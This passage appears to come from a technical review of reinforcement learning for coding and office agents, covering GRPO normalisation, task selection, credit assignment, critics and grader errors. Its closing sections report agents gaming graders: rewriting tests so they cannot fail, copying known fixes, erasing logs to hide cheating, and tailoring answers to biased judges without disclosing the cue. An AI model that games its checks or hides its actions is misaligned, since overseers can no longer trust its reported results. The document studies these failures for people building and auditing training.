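Without division by the standard deviation, no advantage can exceed 1. A lone success in 64 attempts gets only 1.3 times the weight of a success at a 25% pass rate, compared with 4.6 times under GRPO. This reduces the damage from a fluke, but also gives less weight to a genuine breakthrough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes that lower weight as the drawback of the change, since a few correct answers to a hard question may be a valuable signal.

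Dividing by the standard deviation gives nearly decided prompts more weight relative to evenly split ones, but their total update is still smaller. By Bay and Yearick's formula, GRPO's multiplier for a group split 7 to 1 is 66% of its multiplier for a 4–4 group, and would be 44% without the division. *What Broke & Why* says the division gives the most emphasis to nearly decided prompts, which is true of the single rollout that differs from the rest (−2.65 in the table) but not of the group's total update.

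The division also changes what training maximises. Without it, training maximises the average pass rate, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives, so improving from 5% to 6% on one task counts as much as improving from 50% to 51% on another. Bay and Yearick show that with the division, in large groups, training instead maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is a task's pass rate. This curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so a one-point improvement at 5% counts about 2.3 times as much as one at 50%.

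In a simulation of training on 6,000 tasks in groups of 8, the hardest quarter of the tasks reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. This supports the claim that the division helps with hard tasks. However, each task had its own adjustable number and there was no language model, so nothing learned on one task could help or harm another. The simulation also assumed a perfect grader, so it can't show what happens when some of the rare passes are false.

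*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also objects to GRPO's division by response length. This division spreads a rollout's advantage over its tokens, so a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens. This favors longer responses when the model fails. Several open-source versions of PPO used the same division before GRPO. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead.

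### Groups that teach nothing

If the rollouts in a group all pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The group then doesn't change the model, although the developer has paid to run every rollout. Dropping the division makes no difference, because the reward minus the mean is already 0.

A group helps only if it contains at least one pass and one failure. For a task with pass rate p and a group of G rollouts, the chance of this is

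1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

At a pass rate of 2%, the chance that all 8 rollouts fail is 0.98⁸, or 85%. The chance that all 8 pass is practically zero, which leaves a 15% chance of a mixed group. With 64 rollouts the chance of a mixed group is 73%, and with 128 it is 92%. An easy task that the model passes 98% of the time also has only a 15% chance of giving a mixed group of 8.

Bay and Yearick applied this to 215,608 mathematics problems with known pass rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. A group size of 8 would produce uniform groups on 44% of the problems, and a group size of 64 would still do so on 17%. In 64 recorded attempts at each problem, the model had never solved 4% of the problems and had always solved 7.2%. A larger group does not help when a task's true pass rate is 0 or 100%.

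The share of wasted groups also grows as training succeeds, because the model starts passing every attempt on more tasks. By the end of a run, a collection of tasks that initially suited the model can be mostly useless for training it.

### Choosing tasks by pass rate

Developers therefore filter tasks by pass rate. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum of about 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Below that, even large groups often contain no successes. This happens to about half of groups of 64 at a pass rate of 1%, and to about half of groups of 128 at 0.5%. Fu and colleagues used a much stricter filter for OpenSWE, keeping tasks that a model solved once or twice in four attempts.

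A minimum this low requires a very accurate grader, because successes on tasks with low pass rates carry the most weight and are also the most likely to be false. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, about half of the passes are false on a task with a measured pass rate of 2%. On a task with a measured pass rate of 50%, the same grader's errors make up only about 1% of passes.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches around 70% and moving on to harder ones. This is probably because the pass rate can then rise by at most 30 points, while the same compute could go to a task with 95 points left to gain. Uniform groups can't be the reason, since at 70% a group of 8 attempts still contains both passes and failures 94% of the time, and the update is close to its largest possible size.

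Developers can also discard uniform groups as they appear. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, runs extra rollouts and keeps only the mixed groups, so that every update uses a full batch. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this raised the pass rate on the hardest tasks fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many rollouts. Each extra rollout for an agent occupies a sandbox, perhaps for hours, while a rollout on a mathematics problem only generates text. Discarding a group avoids the computation for its update, but its attempts have already been run, so it is usually better to predict which tasks will give mixed groups and run only those.

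That prediction requires an up-to-date estimate of each task's difficulty. The method in *Prompts Live on an Arc* uses such estimates to choose which tasks to sample during training. A simpler approach is to start with easy tasks and add harder ones, or to mix easy and hard tasks. One person told Barber and Denain that a good mix might include tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable after some training on the others. This relies on the tasks sharing skills, which another interviewee named as a separate requirement.

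Group size could also vary with difficulty. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task with a 50% pass rate needs 11 rollouts to give, on average, 95% of the update that a very large group would give, while a task with a 5% pass rate needs 69. A single group size therefore uses too many rollouts on tasks of medium difficulty and too few on hard ones.

### One score for hundreds of actions

The methods described so far treat a rollout as a single unit. That is reasonable for a short answer, but an agent might make 300 tool calls and receive one score at the end. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which calls contributed to the result. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls it the core bottleneck in this kind of training and argues that multi-step tasks make it a different kind of problem as well as a harder one. In GRPO, every token in a rollout has the same advantage,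 so a successful rollout reinforces the agent's mistakes as strongly as the steps that fixed them.

Such errors average out over many rollouts, but the number needed grows with the length of the task. The update adds up a contribution from every action, each multiplied by the same score, and actions that didn't affect the outcome contribute only noise. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the noise that is proportional to the number of actions, provided the reward stays between 0 and 1.

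They also measured the noise in two simulated control problems, a swinging pendulum and a running robot, by estimating roughly how many rollouts a batch needs before the signal outweighs the noise. Lengthening the tasks from 5 actions to 200, a factor of 40, raised this number from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the robot. The models were small networks, not language models, but the growth is close to what the bound allows.

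One remedy is to give rewards along the way. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, a collection of training environments, compared four algorithms on eight of them with small language models:

- REINFORCE, which credits each turn with the rewards that come after it.
- ReBN, their own variant, which also subtracts the mean of these later rewards and divides by their standard deviation, using all the turns in the batch.
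- PPO, which trains a second model to predict future rewards.
- GRPO, which gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage.

GRPO did reasonably well on the three single-turn environments. It fell behind on number guessing and Sudoku, where the environment gives a reward at each turn and GRPO adds the rewards into one total. PPO had the best score on the hardest Sudoku environment but did poorly on Minesweeper, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training its second model reliably. ReBN matched or beat both PPO and GRPO in every environment.

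The comparison favours methods that can use rewards at each turn, which most coding tasks don't provide. GRPO's disadvantage was smaller on question answering and mathematics with tools, where the reward comes mostly at the end. Repositories with hidden tests are more like these tasks than like Sudoku.

Rewards per turn also allow a discount factor, which makes a reward worth less the longer it takes to arrive. In the guessing game, the agent looks for a number between 1 and 50 and is told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. With a discount, the agent learned to halve the range each time, which takes about six guesses. Ordinary GRPO gives the same credit for a win in six turns as for a win in twenty, so developers who use it have to limit the number of turns instead.

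Rewarding each step still requires a way to produce those rewards. *TRCA* (2026) scores every step against a rubric. *TRACE* (2026), a method for search agents, estimates at each tool call how promising the unfinished rollout looks, and credits the call with the change in that estimate. Its training runs began to improve earlier than runs with only a final score. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blends credit for the whole rollout with credit for each step, and sets the blend according to the probability the model gave its own response. It reports the highest average success among the methods it compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping, using models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These results come from the methods' own designers, who don't test the methods against each other.

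### Learned value estimates

The second model in PPO, the *critic*, reads an unfinished rollout and predicts the final reward. Suppose on the date library the critic predicts 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after the agent reproduces the error, and 0.2 after the agent edits the wrong file. Reproducing the error then gets a credit of +0.3, and the bad edit gets −0.4 even if the rollout later passes.

These credits are only as accurate as the critic's predictions. PPO can instead use the critic only as a baseline, giving each step the actual final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. This makes the update noisier, but errors in the critic's predictions no longer bias it. A setting called λ blends the two approaches. Critics also take up memory and compute. For this reason, and because their predictions were unreliable, most open-source developers dropped them after DeepSeek's success with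 GRPO. Yang and colleagues found in mid-2026 that methods without a critic still dominated.

Long agent tasks have revived interest in critics. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent, gives three reasons for choosing PPO over GRPO:

- Software that runs agents often splits a session into several pieces, for example when it summarises earlier work to save space. The pieces have different starting points, so they don't form a natural group for GRPO to compare.
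- During training, the critic can see information that the agent can't, such as test results, which makes its predictions better.
- PPO can penalise a single bad tool call without penalising the whole rollout.

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on command-line tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter model. PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher when each update used 128 or 512 rollouts, but all the methods came within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. With 128 rollouts per update, PPO matched GRPO's result at 512 in about a quarter of the GPU time. At 2,048, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less GPU time. On short mathematics problems, GRPO caught up at smaller batch sizes and overtook the version of PPO that relied most on the critic's predictions. So a critic is worth using mainly when each update has few rollouts, though on longer tasks it remains useful at larger batch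 sizes. The command-line figures come from one training run per setting and exclude the resources needed to run the sandboxes, which would make large batches less efficient.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's T1 agent, a 122-billion-parameter model, on command-line tasks that can take 300 tool calls or more. Their first attempt used a reward of 1 or 0 and never beat the starting model. They then rewarded each rollout with the number of checks it passed, divided by 20, so that two failed attempts could have different scores. The reward still came at the end, and the critic distributed credit over the steps. They ran one rollout per task, so there was no group of rollouts to compare and the critic was the only baseline. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer version of the command-line benchmark, the agent's score rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

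It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the partial credit, because the successful run also used different tasks and a critic that had already trained for a full pass over another collection. The untrained critic in the failed run made such bad predictions that using them added noise for about half of the run. However, when Yang, Shi and colleagues improved only the critic in separate experiments with a smaller model, the reward stayed flat.

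*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) found that a critic can get worse as tasks get longer. On tasks that took at least 5 steps, PPO solved 91% and GRPO 85%. At 10 steps, GRPO solved 68% and PPO 56%. At 15 steps, GRPO solved 41%, while PPO became ineffective because its critic could not learn to predict a reward that came only at the end. The paper's own method did best at 15 steps, solving 53%. It uses evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and move towards those that score better, without assigning credit to individual actions.

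This seems to contradict Wei and colleagues, who found that longer tasks favour PPO. The difference may come from their critic, which they trained for 250 updates before the agent began to learn and allowed to see the grading tests and the target state of the sandbox. A critic that makes a simpler prediction may also be enough. In *SPPO* (2026), standard PPO struggled on long mathematical reasoning, but it worked well with a critic that made a single prediction per problem, the model's chance of solving it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way with one rollout per problem averaged 48.1, compared with 47.1 for GRPO with eight.

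## How attempts are graded, and how graders err

None of the methods for updating a model checks whether the reward is correct. A grader can pass a failed attempt (a *false positive*) or fail a correct one (a *false negative*), and either error updates the model in the wrong direction. Which error is more common depends mainly on what the grader checks. Gupta and Joshi (2026) collect much of the evidence in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

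### Matching the answer

The simplest grader finds the final answer in the model's output, standardizes its format and compares it with a reference answer. This works for mathematics problems and for agent tasks that end in a fact, such as the cheapest listing on the Airbnb copy. It takes almost no compute to run, but someone has to supply the correct answer. Because the grader checks only the answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation.

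Most errors made by a grader that compares text with a reference answer are false negatives. If the reference answer is "1/2", for example, the grader will reject "0.5". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of widely used mathematics graders on rewritten but mathematically identical versions of the reference answer. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Other research found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers such graders accept are right, but that they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

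### Running the tests

A unit-test grader looks at even less of the attempt, since it runs the code without examining it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version of about 20 lines. This grader puts the model's code and the tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests for at most three seconds, and reads the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. The reward is 1 if the exit code is zero, which means the tests passed, and 0 if it is any other number or the tests time out. This method mainly requires a sandbox, time to run the tests, and the work of writing good ones.

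Wrong code can pass if the tests don't cover the mistake. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Rajan (2026) searched for incorrect patches that would still pass, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified and for at least 25% of those from R2E-Gym, another public collection.

OpenAI's audits found errors in the other direction. In February 2026, the company reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined in SWE-bench Verified had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure, so the rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems would have flawed tests. OpenAI also judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, to be broken.

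Both are benchmarks, so these figures don't measure the tasks that labs train on, which could well be worse. People had checked the problems in SWE-bench Verified by hand, while the large mined collections rely on automatic checks and often on tests that a model wrote. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the project's own fix.

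Verifiable rewards can be gamed even when the checker works correctly, because the check may not match the intended task. Lean, a proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement expresses the problem someone wanted solved. Likewise, a test runner can correctly report that the tests passed even if they don't test for the intended behavior. One survey that Gupta and Joshi discuss nevertheless says that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking, since a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

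### Checking the final state

For office tasks, the grader often compares the environment's data before and after the attempt, as the code in *Agent World Model* does. For example, if an agent has to move a hotel guest's booking to Friday, the grader can query the database to check that the guest has a booking for Friday and no longer has the old one.

Some graders query the database after an attempt to check whether it is in the required state. The agent can reach that state through any sequence of tools, which is useful because several usually work well. But the grader doesn't detect damage outside its query. If the agent was asked to book a room and cancelled another guest's booking to free one up, the attempt would still pass. A stricter grader could compare the whole database with one expected result, but it would then fail an agent that chose a different, equally suitable room. The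 check takes little compute to run, but whoever writes it has to anticipate both problems, and it needs full access to the data, which a live service won't provide.

There is less evidence on these graders. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of scripts that grade tool use, in which 13 frontier models exploited the scripts at rates between 0% and 22.3%. The audit tested finished models, and the survey found no study of how such errors affect training.

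### Asking a language model

For work scored against a rubric, such as a slide deck, the developer can have a second language model judge whether the attempt meets each criterion. This judge can assess qualities that tests miss, such as tone, structure and the reasoning behind an answer. It also takes much more compute, because every attempt needs at least one more model run. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that judges that write a critique before scoring give richer feedback but are slower. They suggest using lightweight graders, or a cascade of them, when many attempts need scoring.

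Language models used as graders tend to accept too many wrong answers. In one study cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some language model judges accept a response that consists of a single colon. Llama-3-70B accepted inputs like this, including stock openings such as "Thought process:", 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. Both models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they make the same mistakes. In one study, nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes.

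### What random errors cost

Suppose that a grader passes a share A of failed attempts and fails a share B of correct ones. If the true pass rate is p, the observed pass rate is

(1 − B)p + A(1 − p) = A + (1 − A − B)p

For example, if A is 10% and B is 20%, a true pass rate of 30% gives an observed rate of 31%, of which 24 points are real successes and 7 are false ones. If the true rate rises to 40%, the observed rate rises to 38%. The ten-point improvement looks like seven because 1 − A − B is 0.7. The constant term A disappears when the training program subtracts the group's average.

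Individual attempts give the same result. A correct attempt earns 0.8 on average and a failed one earns 0.1, a difference of 0.7. As long as 1 − A − B is positive and the errors are random, training still favors correct attempts, but with a weaker signal. If it is zero, the reward doesn't distinguish correct attempts from failed ones. If it is negative, failed attempts earn more on average than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

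Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. In their simplified model, the share of bad attempts, q, shrinks at a speed proportional to

(1 − A − B) × q²(1 − q)² / (standard deviation of the observed rewards)

If the first factor is positive, q eventually falls to zero, so noise affects how long training takes but not where it ends. The delay can be long, though. Late in training, if there are no false negatives, q falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of updates, so halving q takes about 1.4 times as many updates in total. With any false negatives, q falls in proportion to 1/t, and halving it takes twice as many.

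In experiments on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But training runs are finite, and the type of error also mattered. At a factor of 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a correct grader.

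### Experiments with noisy rewards

Some experiments have found that models can tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the average reward gap between correct and incorrect answers was still 0.4 times its original size.

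In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. With a fixed probability, the noise rate, they reversed every test result for a group of attempts. The score on separate problems stayed within one point of the noise-free run at noise rates up to 20%, fell by two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the true loss at 20% noise could be nearly three points.

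This kind of noise reverses all the rewards in a group, which reverses the sign of every advantage. At a noise rate of 20%, four groups in five push the model the right way and one pushes it the opposite way, which leaves 60% of the signal. The formula also gives 60%, because A and B are both 0.2.

Reversing the grades of single attempts instead of whole groups did more harm, lowering scores by about 3 to 5 points at a noise rate of 10%, though most of these figures come from one or two runs. One likely reason for the greater harm is that a single false pass among failures gets a very large advantage. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass them. A 30-billion-parameter grader gave a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests, while a 4-billion-parameter grader gave 0.704.

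In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that training on wrong answers does harm a model. An earlier experiment had trained a model on answers that were supposedly all wrong and got results close to those from correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, the model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

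In a sample of 600 tasks that ask for a database query, researchers found and corrected human errors in 372. Models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors largely cancelled out. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, and in Zhu and Kang's mathematics data it was an answer the model already tended to give. Even so, when 10% of the answers were wrong, the average loss was only 1.5 points. That loss is real, but "destructive" better describes the effect of higher noise rates.

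Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, estimate how often the grader passes wrong answers and fails right ones, then adjust the training update to compensate. The correction improved results with both artificial noise and real graders, but it failed in Zhu and Kang's tests, where the errors depended on the question.

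Tolerance for noise also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, while Llama got worse at 50%. Qwen results need particular caution because, in one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, possibly because the model had already seen many of the problems. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model.

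### Errors that an agent can learn to cause

The formula assumes that every incorrect attempt has the same chance of being accepted. That assumption is false if the grader always accepts one particular wrong approach.

Suppose that 10% of attempts solve a task, 1% use a trick that always fools the grader, and the other 89% fail without fooling it. Only one in 90 failed attempts passes, so A, the share of failed attempts that pass, is about 1%. With no false negatives, the factor 1 − A − B is about 0.99, and the grader looks almost perfect. But the trick earns the reward every time, as a correct solution does. As training removes the ordinary failures, the trick accounts for a growing share of the failed attempts that remain, and A rises towards 100%.

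In Rad and colleagues' model, when several approaches all earn the reward, the one that starts out most common eventually displaces the others. In this example, the correct solution would displace the trick, but if only 0.5% of attempts solved the task, the trick would win out. A grader flaw that is harmless on an easy task can therefore ruin training on a hard one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by building specific errors into a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct grader, accuracy reached about 86%. The errors had very different effects:

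- **Rejecting a common format.** The model learned to avoid the format, which delayed its progress but hardly changed the final result.
- **Rejecting every answer in English.** Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.
- **Accepting answers that were roughly right.** Within about 50 steps, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stalled.
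- **Accepting any response that contained "Certainly".** Accuracy stalled at about 64%.
- **Accepting any response that contained "python".** Accuracy collapsed to 0.6%.

The two words had different effects because of what the model wrote along with them. Responses that began with "Certainly" continued with ordinary arithmetic, most of it correct. Responses that mentioned Python contained unexecuted code followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing it would get from a correct grader. A common trigger with a negative value led to collapse, and one with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out.

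The grader's error rate before training poorly predicted how much its errors would harm the model. A grader that accepted rough answers only on one side of the correct value initially made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but the model trained with it ended up worse.

Models don't always learn to exploit a grader's consistent errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared models trained on the same 250 MBPP problems with two sets of tests: the original set, with about three tests per problem, and an extended set, with about 105. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the false passes were real bugs. Yet the models trained on the extended tests scored only 0.2 points higher on separate problems, and the share of false passes didn't grow during training.

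The likely explanation is that each weak test suite let through mistakes specific to its own problem, so the models had no general trick to learn. They were also small (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and trained for only 400 steps. A stronger model trained for longer has more opportunity to find a trick that works across tasks.

The puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describe a set of trains and say which ones go east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car", and write it as a short logic program. An ordinary grader runs the program and checks that it labels every train correctly. A model can satisfy this grader without finding any rule, by writing a program that lists the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east".

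To catch this, they ran each program again after renaming the trains and cars. A real rule still works because the red cars are still red, but a list of train names fails because "train 0" no longer exists. They call a program a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts and GPT-5 nano produced 368, including 184 on the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and just over 80 at high. The models trained without verifiable rewards, such as GPT-4o, produced none.

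This comparison of finished models can't show that training caused the shortcuts. How OpenAI trained its models is partly a guess, and the models differ in many other ways. Two Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards also produced no shortcuts. Olmo-3.1 32B, which received more of this training than its predecessor, produced 13.

The paper's training experiment is stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the ordinary grader and one with the grader that renames the trains. In the run with the ordinary grader, scores from both graders rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the run with the renaming grader, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had one run per grader and used one kind of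 puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the grader.

The model in that experiment exploited a gap in what the grader checked but did not alter the grader. Agents with a command line have more options. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, in which the agent actively exploits a leak, for example by retrieving the real fix from the internet. An agent may also be able to tamper with the tests.

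### Partial credit

When every attempt at a task fails, a developer can still get a training signal by rewarding the fraction of tests that pass. *MAS-OPD* (2026), a method for training teams of models, gives a coding model 10% of the reward for code that builds, 10% for code that runs, and up to 80% for the fraction of tests the code passes. Tencent used a similar reward for its T1 agent.

Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose the date library has one new test for the leap-year bug and 19 old tests. An agent that does nothing passes the 19 old tests and earns 0.95. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks two other cases earns 0.90, so the training signal favours doing nothing. The developer can avoid this by giving credit only for tests that failed on the original code, and only if the 19 old tests still pass.

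What a grader measures also matters. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains models to write tests, and 80% of the reward depends on how many deliberately broken versions of the code the tests catch. It gives no reward for coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. A model could raise coverage with tests that run a function and check only that it returns something.

Using a separate model to score each reasoning step helps developers choose between finished answers, but Gupta and Joshi report that this method is easy to exploit in training. In one study, rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means much of the improvement was in wording.

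### Writing, design and research

Training on rubric scores can help. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge with a checklist that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but produced better models when used for training. The rubric's quality also matters. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a model trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. In one experiment, reversing the criteria lowered the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did only moderate harm.

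A judge can be too inaccurate to be worth using. In one comparison, training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the model worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. These figures are only a rough guide, because accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how well a judge will grade answers that a model has learned to write to get high scores from it.

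Several training experiments have measured that problem. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge prevented this increase, but when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The model had learned to meet the criteria, but a more accurate judge can't make up for criteria that leave out much of what makes an answer good.

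In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. In the most extreme case, the judge accepted stock openings, and 94.26% of the model's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:". A developer would notice that at once, but exploitation is harder to notice when the final evaluation has the same weakness as the training judge. In one study of creative writing, models trained with reasoning judges won 89.6% of comparisons on a benchmark by writing text that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them.

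There is much less evidence on software design and research. A rubric is an obvious addition where tests don't measure the quality of a patch's design. *CodeMidas* (2026) mentions Agentic Rubrics, a method that scores patches against criteria based on the project's own code, without running tests. But most of the training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used mathematics problems, and the rubric experiments mainly covered medical answers, science questions and general writing. Research is also harder to grade because a judge may have to repeat part of the work to find out whether a plausible conclusion is true.

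## How agents learn to cheat

An agent with a command line can search the sandbox, read files it was not meant to see, and sometimes change the program that grades it. It learns to cheat the same way it learns everything else in training. When an attempt earns the reward without completing the task, the training update makes the steps in that attempt more likely, so the agent repeats them in later attempts, including on other tasks with the same weakness.

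### From one attempt to a habit

Suppose the sandbox for the invented date library still contains a newer release of the library, in which February 2024 has 29 days. An agent that lists the installed packages for some ordinary reason may notice the newer release and copy the corrected function. If this happens in one attempt in 1,000, a developer who reads a few dozen transcripts will probably miss it, but a training run with 100,000 attempts at tasks with similar leftovers will contain about 100 cases.

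If the other attempts in the group fail, GRPO strongly reinforces every token of the successful one. Few of those tokens concern leap years. The rest include the agent's reasoning ("a newer version may already have the fix") and the command it used to search for one. The same kind of search may work on the next task, where the corrected function is no use, so training keeps reinforcing the search.

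An agent can also find an exploit by reasoning, for example by reading a checking script and working out what it doesn't check. Pretraining helps with this because the training data includes a lot of text about how programmers test software.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes how two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, learned to cheat while training on medium and hard programming problems whose tests they could rewrite. At first they rewrote the tests badly and earned no reward. They went back to trying to solve the problems, but solved few. Later they returned to the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that could not fail, and successful hacking dominated the rest of training. The paper suggests that the honest middle phase taught the models what a passing result looks like, which is plausible, but the training curves alone can't establish it. A developer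 who looked only at that phase would have concluded that the models had stopped cheating.

Researchers often tell the model about a loophole instead of waiting for it to find one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Researchers can describe the loophole in the model's instructions, or first train the model on invented documents that mention it. The experiment scores each program with two graders, an exploitable one that supplies the reward and a strict one used only for auditing. The gap between the two pass rates shows how much of the score comes from hacking, which can't be seen from the reward curve alone. Such experiments show what happens after an agent knows of an exploit, but not how often agents find one unaided.

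Cheating learned on some tasks can carry over to new ones. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding environments with exploitable graders, then measured the model's hacking on coding tasks not used in that training. Some copies of the model had first gone through character training, which teaches a set of rules or values, but this did not prevent the hacking. Most of the test tasks had no honest solution, so the results don't measure how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

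An exploit can spread from one task to another only if both have the same weakness. The leaky test suites in Zhang's experiment seem not to have shared one. Cheating can also affect behaviour well outside the tasks that rewarded it. In an Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive.

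### What agents exploit

The simplest exploits target the tests. An agent that knows which values the tests expect can print those values without writing a general algorithm. Liu and Hu (2026) give this example in their review of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. In the date library, the agent could write a function that returns 29 for February 2024 but is still wrong for February 2028. If the agent can edit the test files, it can also weaken the tests.

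Other agents find an existing answer and copy it. OpenAI reports in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that the vast majority of cheating involves answers on public websites or in version history. Better tests don't prevent this, because a copied fix is correct and will pass any fair test.

Cursor, which makes a programming editor, estimated how much access to known fixes raises scores by running models on SWE-bench-style benchmarks in a standard setup and a stricter one. The pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting fell from 91.2% to 82.0% in the stricter setup. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap in the study on SWE-bench Pro. The company no longer considers the model's standard score on that benchmark reliable, because it reflects both coding ability and access to known fixes. Some of the gap could also come from the stricter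 setup making honest work harder.

A third group of exploits targets the grading program. An agent might change the code that measures its speed, or submit files that have the right names and fields but no real content. OpenAI also found models trying to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. The company said that none of the attempts it saw to alter records of tool use changed the logs its graders and monitors read, and that there was little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

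When the grader is a language model, an agent can learn to exploit its biases. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin of Scale AI, describes a simplified version of this. The prompts contained a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and the models were rewarded for choosing the answer the cue suggested, even when it was wrong. They learned to choose that answer, and usually justified it without mentioning the cue. A biased judge of slide decks or reports creates the same incentive, and the resulting work may show no sign that the agent tailored it to the judge's bias.

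### The copied library

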